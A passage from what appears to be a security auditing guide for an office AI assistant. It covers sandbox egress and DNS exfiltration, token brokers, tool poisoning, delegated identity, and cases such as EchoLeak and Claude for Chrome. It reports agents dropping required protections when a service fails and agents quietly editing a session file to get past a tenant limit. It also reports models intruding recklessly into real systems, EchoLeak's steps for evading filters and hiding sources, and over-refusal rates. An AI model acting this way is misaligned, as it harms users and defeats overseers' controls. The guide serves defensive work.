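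To test the network restrictions, the auditor makes three harmless requests from inside the sandbox: one to an approved destination, one to an unapproved destination, and a DNS lookup for an outside domain. They repeat the test wherever a part of the system connects to a network, since the sandbox, the harness and the supplier's connector may run on different machines. The auditor should also check the approved destinations, because agents can exploit them, as OpenAI's agents did with a package service. A firewall around the sandbox doesn't restrict the manager's browser, which may load images from the web automatically.

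NVIDIA's team found that tight egress rules made its attacks slower and less reliable. Without a direct connection to the machine, the testers had to get the agent to carry out every step, and start new sessions when it began refusing.

#### The AgentCore sandbox

Domain Name System (DNS) lookups are easy to overlook, but they can carry information out even when the firewall blocks every direct connection. DNS translates names into network addresses, and a lookup for an outside name may end at a server that the name's owner controls.

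AWS originally described the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's Code Interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, BeyondTrust told AWS that programs in this mode could still look up external domain names. BeyondTrust later demonstrated that an outsider could use these lookups to control a program in the sandbox and extract data. Unit 42 found the same gap and reported it that November.

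AWS reproduced the problem within days and deployed a fix on 1 November, but withdrew it. In December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead, although it rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10. In a public statement, AWS said its services were "operating as expected", because the sandbox needed DNS to reach Amazon's storage service, S3. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS fixed the problem on 15 April. AWS now promises only "limited external network access to AWS services" on its *Resource management* page.

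Both reports describe demonstrations by researchers, with no known attack on a customer. An attacker would first have needed to run a program in the sandbox, but that is easier when an agent writes programs after reading strangers' files. Unit 42 adds that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often give the interpreter permissions they would never give one with internet access.

After the fix, a cloud-security practitioner compared the network modes in his own AWS account. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same lookups and connections in each mode on 26 April:

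| Configuration | Could look up outside names | Could connect to the tested outside servers |
|---|---|---|
| Public mode | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox mode | No | No, apart from Amazon's S3 |
| VPC mode, no DNS firewall | Yes | No |
| VPC mode with DNS firewall | No | No |

VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. AWS had recommended it for complete isolation and had told Unit 42 that customers could add a DNS firewall to it. Gebala's test supports adding one, since it showed that DNS lookups left a path open for sending data out. Gebala did not try to send any data that way.

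Checking only the settings would have missed this path. AWS's automated rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks an interpreter as non-compliant if its mode is Public or Sandbox, and passes one in VPC mode with or without a DNS firewall. In Gebala's test, Sandbox mode blocked outside lookups but would have failed this rule, while VPC mode without a DNS firewall allowed them and would have passed. Gebala also noticed that AWS's built-in interpreter was missing from the list returned by its API, so an auditor who relied on that list could overlook it.

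#### Anthropic's test environments

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the internet.

The incidents are better evidence of how long an open connection can go unnoticed than of what an office assistant would do, because they happened in test environments where models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until July, when Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations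 that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It later concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In its August post, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to block all outside connections by default, except to the model's API. It also advises them to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of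 the exercise.

The firm could automate the network check. Before each session, the harness would try a forbidden lookup and a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox, and would not start the agent if either succeeded.

### Secrets and token brokers

Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in. Programmers often supply them through environment variables, which are settings a program can read from memory. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the firm's own code runs in that environment. But an agent that can run commands can print these variables. The red team also found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command histories. Even when the team couldn't connect directly to the machine, it could often get the agent to reveal credentials in the chat.

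A token broker avoids giving the agent a lasting secret. It is a separate service that holds the firm's long-lived credentials and issues temporary ones. In the firm's assistant, a mail search might work as follows:

1. The harness asks the broker for access to the account manager's mail.
2. The broker checks who made the request and what the task is.
3. It issues a token that allows only reading, only in that mailbox, for five minutes.
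4. The mail tool uses the token outside the sandbox, and the model receives only the messages.
5. The broker revokes the token when the search ends.

On the test copy, the auditor replaces the real credentials with recognisable fake ones and searches for them in the context, the sandbox's files and its environment variables. The auditor then tests a temporary token for reading one mailbox, which should fail when used to read another mailbox, to send mail, or after it expires or the broker revokes it.

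A broker limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it cannot detect when the agent uses a valid one for the wrong purpose. If a customer's email leads the assistant to search the manager's mailbox for contracts, the token permits the search. Some environments also expose their credentials to the code they run. In AgentCore's Code Interpreter, Unit 42 could read the credentials of the assigned role. An auditor should assume that any program running there has all of that role's rights.

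### Tools from outside suppliers

The firm's connector uses MCP, so the connector itself supplies the descriptions of its tools, which the harness adds to the model's context alongside the firm's own instructions. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists "tool poisoning" among the main threats to agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a tool's description or other metadata, and the instructions change the model's behaviour. The attack may work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the description is already in the context. An auditor should therefore treat tool descriptions as untrusted text, like an email from a customer.

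The firm's approval covers only the version of a tool that someone reviewed, because the harness may fetch the descriptions again each time it connects and the supplier may update the code at any time. The firm can fix the version of any connector it runs itself and store a digital fingerprint of each approved description. The harness then compares fingerprints at every connection and rejects any tool whose description has changed until someone reviews it. To test this, the auditor changes one word of a description on the test copy and checks whether the tool still loads.

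A supplier that runs the connector on its own servers can change what a tool does without altering the tool's description, so a fingerprint of the description won't reveal the change. The firm's remaining protection is to limit the connector's rights, for example with a token that gives access to one folder instead of the whole drive.

### Checks on individual calls

The controls described so far limit what the assistant can do, but many harmful calls fall within those limits. For example, the assistant often has a good reason to send email, so the limits must allow it. Several research systems therefore compare each tool call with the current task before the harness runs it.

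*Progent* (2025) adds rules that allow or forbid particular calls to an agent's tools. A rule might let the agent send mail only to the customer named in the request. A person can write the rules, or a language model can draft them for each request and update them as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that handwritten rules are prone to error and that Progent does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers. Letting the model update the rules is also risky, because an instruction planted in a tool's result might cause it to loosen them.

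*AC4A* (2026) applies permissions to parts of a web page as well as to ordinary tools. In its example, an agent opens an online game's list of past matches. With no permissions, the agent sees solid boxes in place of the matches. With read permission, it sees the matches but not the buttons that delete them. The same approach could let the firm's assistant use a web-based customer system without being able to press "delete".

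#### The intent-graph audit

The audit that Shavit, who works at the security company Silverfort, published in November 2026 takes the rules from the user's request. Before the agent reads any email or document, a language model receives the request, the system's instructions and the list of available tools. It writes a plan called an intent graph:

G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R)

V is the set of steps, and E records which steps must come before others. Λ gives the tools allowed at each step, Π gives conditions on their arguments, and R marks the steps the agent may repeat. For the account manager's request, the plan might contain a mail search, a customer lookup and a draft reply, with the search limited to that customer's messages.

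Ordinary code then checks every call. It blocks a call if the tool is missing from the plan or comes too early, and flags a call whose arguments break a condition. Writing the plan takes about 3.6 seconds per task, and each check takes a few millionths of a second. An instruction planted in an email cannot add a step, because the model finished the plan before the agent opened the email. In one of Shavit's examples, a user asks who else is coming to an event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email a stranger. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email.

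Shavit tested the audit on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks with planted instructions. These are the results for 76 tasks that played no part in the design:

| Checks applied | Attacks that still succeed | Legitimate tasks with at least one flagged or blocked call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Allowed tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools and order of steps | 8.1% | 28.5% |
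| Allowed tools and conditions on arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| All checks | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The simple list of allowed tools provides 35.5 of the 42.4 percentage points of improvement. The remaining checks prevent some further attacks, but they more than double the number of legitimate tasks that are interrupted. At a firm with 1,000 legitimate requests a day, the full audit would interrupt about 400, probably too many for a person to review carefully.

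A simpler version skips tools that only read the user's own data and ignores the order of steps. It blocks 8.8% of legitimate tasks and flags a call in 25.4% of them, while 4.3% of attacks still reach a harmful step. For most firms, this looks like the better trade-off.

Shavit produced all these security figures by applying the checks to recorded logs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An attack counted as stopped if the audit would have caught the first malicious call (or, for the leaner version, the first harmful one). After a block, a live agent might carry out the attack another way, in which case the replay overstates the protection, or find a legitimate way to finish the task, in which case it overstates the number of tasks lost. A simpler defence in AgentDojo, where a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed in live runs without reducing the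 number of tasks completed.

Shavit also ran a live test with a newer model, GPT-5.2. None of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so there was nothing for the audit to improve. Twenty attempts are too few to show that the model is immune. No test has yet shown that the audit works on a live agent, or against attackers who know how it works. The audit also relies on the list of tools being trustworthy, so it does not protect against a supplier that changes a tool's description after approval.

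### When a protective step fails

Agents often improvise when something goes wrong. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked working passwords. A test in which every service works would not reveal this kind of behaviour.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a security step fails. It tested seven models on 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries, each with a required protection, such as scanning a file before uploading it. In some runs the researchers made the protective service fail, without planting any instructions. An attacker might cause the same failure by using up a request limit that the service shares with other programs.

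The agent dropped the protection and carried on after a targeted failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), and after a failure at a random point in 9 of 247 runs. It still completed the requested task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

Even when every service worked, agents skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, but in 25 of its 36 targeted-failure runs it had ignored the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its own. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better, but models differ enough that a firm should test the one it uses.

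Clearer error messages did not reliably help. In a second experiment, agents continued in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made some models more likely to drop the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times.

The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, attaches each security requirement to the final action, whichever tools the agent uses to get there. Just before an upload, for example, it computes the set of unmet requirements:

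U = {o ∈ O : o lacks valid evidence}

O is the set of requirements for that action, and the upload proceeds only if U is empty. The evidence must match the current file, so a scan of an earlier version does not count. In 864 further runs there were 97 violations, none of them in the 576 runs that used this control. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a check covering every route should produce that result.

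When the protective service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also gave the agent another way to meet the requirement, the model completed 21 of 33, all with the protection in place. If a firm only blocks unsafe actions, its staff may start looking for ways around the control.

The auditor can switch off the attachment scanner, the token broker and the permission service one at a time on the test copy of the firm's assistant. Each should fail once in some runs and several times in others, sometimes with a clear error and sometimes with no response. The auditor then checks the mail server and the database to see what the assistant did, since the assistant may report only that it finished the task.

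## Identity and delegated authority

A token broker must identify the requester to limit a search to one mailbox. Every action by the firm's assistant involves three identities: the account manager who makes the request, the assistant that carries it out, and the account or token used to access the mail server or database. That account may be the manager's own or a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

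Problems start when a system merges these identities. If the assistant sends every query under its own account, the database can't distinguish a query for the finance director from one for a trainee, and it returns the same answer to both. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy introduced in a 1988 article about a compiler that had permission to write to the computer's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every permission check passed because the user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

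### Who can reach the agent

Some agents don't check who is talking to them, which NVIDIA calls the most common failure in the agents its red team examined. Several agents held one person's credentials but were open to any authorised user of the internal network, so anyone who could reach the agent could use that person's access. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

An account manager at the firm could easily let her colleagues search her mail by connecting the assistant to her mailbox and then adding it to a team chat, where it answers everyone. For each agent, the auditor therefore lists the people who can message it and the people whose accounts it uses, then asks about anyone who appears only on the first list.

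### Three ways to delegate

A firm can give an agent access to data in three main ways:

| Arrangement | Whom the database sees | Audit question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The assistant | What can this account reach that the most junior user may not? | An employee gets a forbidden record by asking for it |
| User's own token, passed through | The manager | What does the token allow beyond this task, and which programs receive it? | A planted email acts with all the manager's rights |
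| Narrow token issued on the user's behalf | The manager and the assistant | Who decides which user and which limits go into the token? | The broker takes the user's name from text the model wrote |

A shared service account is the easiest option to set up, and a firm may be using one by default. Unit 42 found that default permissions for agents on Vertex AI, a Google Cloud platform, were so broad that an attacker who compromised one agent's service identity could reach data across the customer's project. Unit 42 also reached restricted material in a Google-owned project. In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses. With a shared account, the harness or the tool has to check the user's rights before every query. If a programmer forgets that check, the database can't enforce those rights itself.

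Passing the manager's own token to the database fixes that, because the database then applies the manager's normal permissions. But the manager can probably also delete records and approve discounts, and the token lets the assistant do the same. The database will log the assistant's actions as the manager's. If the harness forwards the token to the supplier's connector, the supplier can use it too.

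A narrow token should carry only the rights in

R = U ∩ A ∩ T

where U is what the user may do, A is what the firm lets the assistant do for anyone, and T is what this task needs. A request to summarise complaints would then get read access to one customer's messages, even though the manager can also delete them. This is the safest of the three arrangements, but it takes the most work. Someone has to define T for each kind of task, and older systems may not accept such tokens. For those systems, a read-only version of the user's own token seems a reasonable compromise.

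### Identifiers come from the session

Whichever arrangement the firm uses, the user's identity must come from the verified login session, never from an argument that the model fills in. The same rule applies to the identity of the tenant, which is one of several organisations that keep their data in a shared database.

Programmers often break this rule for good reasons. In ordinary software, a program sends the tenant's identifier with each request, and the server checks that the user may see that tenant. This works because the program's code determines the identifier. In an agent, the model writes it, possibly after reading a stranger's text. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, express the consequence as a formula:

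Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

A single successful injection can reach the data of every tenant that the user may see, even if the user was working on only one, and the server's check will pass every time.

The paper calls such an agent a stochastic deputy. It holds more authority than the request needs, its choices are partly random, and instructions and data reach it through the same channel. The paper therefore proposes five invariants, or properties that should hold whatever the model does:

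1. No tool has an argument that can select a tenant outside the user's permissions.
2. The permitted tenants come only from a token whose signature the server has verified.
3. A layer below the tools adds the tenant restriction to every query, for example through row-level security in the database.
4. The restriction covers every table that a query touches, including tables it joins to the main one.
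5. All results pass through one function that removes personal details the task does not need.

Baig and colleagues tested the first invariant in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent worked on a task for one hotel, on behalf of a user with access to three. In one version, the reservations tool had a hotel argument, and the server correctly checked it against the user's permissions. In 41 trials of this version, the user asked for another hotel's figures, giving a plausible business reason. The agent tried to read them in 26 trials, and the server allowed all 26. The other 15 trials used GPT-5.6 models, which declined every time.

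It is debatable whether those 26 reads were violations, since the person asking had access to all three hotels. The violations were clearer when the researchers planted an instruction in a guest's note. Gemini 3.1 Pro then fetched another hotel's data in 9 of 18 trials, while the other models did so in none of 48.

When the team removed the hotel argument, no tool call returned another hotel's data in any of the 56 trials with the plausible request. But in 12 of them, an agent with a command line got around the restriction by changing or replacing the file that recorded which hotel the session covered. The agent didn't tell the user in any of these 12 trials. For the experiment, the team had kept this record in an ordinary file, which breaks the second invariant. The production system uses a signed token instead, and it rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials the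 team sent.

The agents also disclosed nothing in the 33 trials that combined the plausible request with a written instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. Fifteen of those trials used the GPT-5.6 models, which had declined the request without the instruction. The evidence that the instruction helps therefore comes from Claude, which went from 18 disclosures in 18 trials to none in 18. The effect is large, but it depends on the model and on the wording of the prompt.

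The paper's formal goal is weaker than its experiment suggests. The goal requires only that reads stay within the tenants the user may see, and the version with the hotel argument already met it. Removing the argument protected the other two hotels only because the session covered a single hotel. An auditor should therefore check both what the session allows and whether any tool definition has an argument that names a user, role or tenant.

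Reused database connections also need testing. If the harness opens a connection for one person and later uses it for another, the first person's permissions may still apply.

### Leaving authorisation to the model

Some permissions depend on facts scattered across business records, such as whether a customer has agreed to share their data. A firm could let the agent look up these facts and decide for itself whether an action is permitted. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents do this.

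The benchmark has 100 office tasks in Chinese, covering risks such as payment fraud, privacy violations and callers who pretend to act for someone else. Each task has two versions with the same request (apart from two older tasks), but a fact in the business records makes the request authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. To pass, an agent has to complete the work in the authorised version and avoid harm in the unauthorised one, so an agent that always refuses or always complies will fail.

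In 42 of the tasks, even reading certain records is restricted. Premature access means opening a protected record before checking the condition that governs it. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and the firm's policy allows access to the recipient's bank details only after verification. An agent that fetches the policy and the bank details together may then find that verification failed and correctly refuse to pay, but it has already read the confidential record. The benchmark counts a read as a violation only if the condition was false, so it does not penalize an agent that reads first and turns out to have had permission.

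These are the results for all 11 model configurations, in per cent:

| Model | Passed both versions | Prohibited reads only | Other harmful actions | Authorised work completed | Would pass if reads did not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 54.3 | 53.1 |
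| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 53.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8 | 16.7 | 8.1 | 52.2 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.5 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5 | 35.7 | 1.9 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7 | 24.7 | 16.7 | 44.7 | 35.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 63.1 | 34.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3 | 28.0 | 32.8 | 59.2 | 36.3 |

The two highest-scoring models are statistically tied but fail in opposite ways. Gemini 4 Neon completes nearly all the legitimate work and never takes a prohibited action, but it often opens records too early. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely opens records too early, but it refuses or defers 31.8% of legitimate requests. Astra passes 72.2% of tasks with restricted records, compared with 10.3% for Neon. Neon passes 94.8% of the other tasks, compared with 50.9% for Astra.

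Across all models, 78.3% of the 1,115 violations in unauthorised versions were premature reads. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence.

Zhao and Lin used trial runs of models to help choose the tasks, so the rates they report don't estimate how often an office assistant would fail. They also wrote a smaller set of tasks in English and finalized it before running any model. Four models passed every task in which reading was unrestricted. On the 12 tasks with restricted records, their pass rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, and in every violation the model read a record too early. Pass rates rose to between 97.2% and 100% when the models were given a checklist of about 60 words that named the conditions to confirm but not whether they held. Only one model's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.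 Writing the checklist also requires knowing which conditions apply, which is what the agents had missed.

These results are strong evidence against relying on the model's judgment alone. They also suggest that ordinary access control would prevent most of the violations. The benchmark's systems carried out every call the agent made, whereas a record store that enforced the condition would have refused the premature reads. If blocking those reads left the rest of each run unchanged, Neon would pass 92.7% of the tasks. Astra would pass only 64.8%, because access control does not prevent unnecessary refusals by the agent. A firm with good access control might therefore choose a different model from a firm without it.

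### The Claude for Chrome case

An agent can also mistake another program for its user. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can act on websites where the user is logged in. A click on Anthropic's website can start any of its nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the extension did not check whether a click came from a person or a script, although the browser supplies that information. Any other extension able to run scripts on Anthropic's website could therefore start one of these tasks in the user's name.

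Manifold Security discovered the flaw. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately, and the rating rose to 9.6. The choice of Claude model made no difference, because the fault was in the extension's code.

Anthropic had already fixed part of the problem in May, after another security company, LayerX, found in April that other extensions could give Claude for Chrome any instruction. The fix restricted those extensions to the nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this limited what other extensions could request, but not which extensions could make requests.

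Manifold reported the missing check on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News unpacked the version dated 7 July and found the check still missing. There was no patch as of 14 July. The published accounts describe demonstrations by researchers, with no known attack on users.

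In August, Anthropic made the extension generally available and let Claude act without asking for approval at every step. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier first checks that each action is safe and matches the user's request. This may well stop an agent that strays from its task. But a forged click supplies the request, so an action can match the request even though the user never made it.

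The same kind of problem appeared in another product in November. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension could misuse Claude Dispatch, which sends work from a phone or browser to an agent on the user's computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch.

### The Dialogflow case

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud service for building customer-service chatbots. Its Code Blocks feature lets developers add their own Python code to a chatbot. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that all the chatbots using Code Blocks in a customer's project ran this code in one shared environment. A developer with permission to edit one chatbot could run code that altered the environment for all of them. The developer could then read conversations and make any of these chatbots ask users for their passwords.

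Customers could grant the edit permission for a single chatbot, so an administrator reviewing permissions would have seen it as limited to that chatbot. In practice, anyone with the permission could affect every chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks. Because an attacker needed the permission first, the realistic attacker is a malicious insider or someone using a compromised developer account, according to a separate article in The Hacker News (2026).

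Varonis, which sells data-security products, reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything. Varonis also knows of no exploitation but advises customers to review past changes to their chatbots. That seems wise, because customers' logs did not record changes to the shared environment.

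An earlier flaw in the same service had a similar effect. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* reports that someone with access to one agent could take over the service account behind it and use that account's wider permissions.

At the firm, anyone who can edit the assistant's instructions or tools may be able to act through it on behalf of every employee who uses it. The auditor should list these editors alongside the people with direct access to the data, and use the test copy to check whether a change to one agent can affect another.

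### A permission trace for a payroll question

Suppose a junior employee in customer support asks the assistant why her team's costs rose this quarter. The shared drive contains a budget summary that she may read and a payroll spreadsheet that only the finance and HR departments may open. With narrow tokens, her request should go as follows:

| Step | Whose identity applies | What should happen | What the auditor checks |
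|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The employee's | The login system opens a session in her name | The session reflects her current role |
| Request | The employee's, from the session | The harness attaches her identity to the request | Typing that she is standing in for the finance director gains her nothing |
| Tool call | The employee's, still from the session | The model supplies only search words | The tool rejects any added user, role or department |
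| Token | The employee's and the assistant's | The broker issues a short-lived token for searching documents on her behalf | The token cannot open the payroll spreadsheet directly |
| Search | The employee's and the assistant's | The document store returns the summary and withholds the spreadsheet | The raw results contain no payroll data, file name or preview |
| Answer | The employee's | The assistant answers from the summary | The answer contains no payroll figures |
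| Log | All three | The log links the employee, the assistant and the token to the search | Someone else can reconstruct who asked for what |

The auditor checks the raw search results because a refusal can hide a violation. If the spreadsheet entered the assistant's context, the assistant read it on behalf of someone with no right to it, regardless of how it answered.

Next, the auditor uses the account of an HR manager, who should get the payroll figures, and asks the same question. Without this run, a search tool that failed for everyone would appear secure. The auditor then switches straight back to the junior employee's account to check whether a reused connection or stored result gives her the manager's access. Adding a saved note that she "may see payroll" should not give her access.

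The budget summary also needs checking because it could reveal a salary. If the support team has only two members and the summary gives their total pay, a member who reads it can subtract her own salary to learn her colleague's. Every permission check would pass, so the owner of the summary would have to remove the figure.

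## Content that outsiders can write

A stranger's text can influence how the assistant uses its permissions, even when every permission is correct. The auditor therefore needs a list of every place where someone outside the firm can put text into the assistant's context.

### Finding the routes

The auditor can most easily start by running a few dozen typical requests on the test copy, saving everything the model reads, and tracing each piece back to whoever could have written it. Anyone with a browser can fill in the "comments" field of a customer record that looks internal if the firm's website copies its contact form into the database.

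The auditor then uses an account with no connection to the firm to send a different meaningless marker through each route, including in names, subject lines and file titles, and searches the saved contexts for the markers. If a marker turns up, its route is open, though the model might not follow an instruction that arrived that way. A marker may be missing only because no request retrieved it, so the auditor also asks the agent questions on the same subject as the marked text.

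Text from outsiders is harder to find once it has been copied between systems. A support system may turn a customer's email into a ticket, and a nightly job may then summarise the ticket in the customer's record. The summary's listed author is then the nightly job, so a search for outside authors would miss it.

For the firm's assistant, the list might look like this, if the harness offers each task only some of the tools:

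| Route | Who can write | Checks on the way in | Tasks that read it | Tools then available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with a staff member's address | Spam and malware filters | Summarising complaints, drafting replies | Mail search, mail sending, customer lookup |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone with a staff member's address | The same filters | Preparing for meetings | Mail search, document search, mail sending |
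| Shared documents | Staff, and outsiders with an editing link | Malware scan | Answering questions about projects | Document search, supplier's connector, mail sending |
| Public web pages | Whoever runs the page or can post on it | None | None, until the firm adds a page reader | None |
| Website contact form | Anyone | A test that blocks automated submissions | Following up new enquiries | Customer lookup, mail sending |
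| Support tickets | Any customer | Customer login | Summarising a customer's history | Customer lookup, mail sending |
| Code repositories | The firm's developers, and authors of the outside packages they use | Code review, for the firm's own code | None, until the assistant helps developers | None |
| Tool results | The supplier, and authors of the files its connector fetches | None | Any task that uses the connector | Whatever that task has |
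| Link parameters | Anyone who can get an employee to click a link | Employee's login | Opening the assistant with a question already filled in | All of them |

The checks in the third column screen for spam, viruses, robots, faulty code and missing logins. None of them screens for instructions aimed at a model, so a polite email that contains such instructions and has no attachment passes them all. The auditor would probably test the contact form first, because anyone can fill it in and the task that reads the submissions can both query the database and send mail. The two unused routes stay on the list because a new feature could open either of them.

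Link parameters, the part of a web address after the question mark, are unusual because they can fill in the assistant's question box. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a flaw where this happened. The outsider's text then arrives as the user's own request, so defences that trust the user above other sources will trust that text too.

### Why "internal" stores are open to outsiders

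Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a store of documents and placing the results in the context. Firms tend to call such a store internal because only staff can search it, but often nobody has asked who can add to it.

In October 2025, NVIDIA wrote that its red team commonly finds broad write access to the data stores that AI assistants retrieve text from. The article doesn't report how many of the dozens of AI applications the team assessed had this weakness. In the article's example, the store includes a user's mailbox, so anyone who knows the address can add text that the assistant may later retrieve. The attacker can aim that text at a single narrow topic, which makes it very hard to spot. The results range from wrong answers on that topic to theft of the user's documents.

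NVIDIA admits that closing this access is difficult, because a summary of the day's email is exactly what people want. It suggests separating the sources instead:

- For email, the application could leave out external messages or search them as a separate source.
- For shared documents, users could choose between their own files, files from people in their organisation, and everything.
- For subjects such as HR rules, the firm could keep an authoritative set of documents that few people can change.

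These separations depend on knowing where text came from, but the store usually records who saved a file, and that person may not have written the text. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a project document, the document counts as internal. The same problem occurs when the firm's contact form saves submissions under the website's own account. An auditor can test this by having an employee copy a marked outside email into a shared document on the test copy, then asking a question with the "my organisation only" setting on.

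### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, privately told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through it with one email. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of Aim, which discovered the flaw. The attack email sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieved the email because its text matched the question. The sender could influence this matching, so Aim's email covered several common office subjects. The model followed the email's instructions and placed sensitive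 data from its context in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent out the address containing the data. Researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

Four defences stood in the way.

The first was a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions. Aim's email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Work email is full of instructions from one person to another, so this one was hard to catch. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train such classifiers on.

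The second was a filter that removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the common way but missed another.

The third was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load images. An attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch content from any address it received. The browser therefore contacted only the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's site.

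Finally, Copilot normally shows which documents it used, but the email contained an instruction not to mention it. Copilot complied, so the employee had no hint that an outsider's message had shaped the answer. This defence depended on the model, which the attacker was already steering.

The link filter and the image policy were deterministic controls that enforced their rules exactly, but both failed because the rules had gaps. The filter's rule omitted a notation, and the policy's rule allowed a site without accounting for what requests could make that site do. An auditor who finds a limit enforced in code still has to check what the rule covers.

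Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. A customer's auditor could have noticed that outside email and internal files shared a context, but only Microsoft could repair the service. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repair work to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft has not published the details, but the paper mentions changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also mentions reported options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts.

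Nobody has reported malicious use of EchoLeak. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and the US cyber agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the public disclosure, according to GCVE's entry *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The attack was a demonstration by researchers, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" against a production system.

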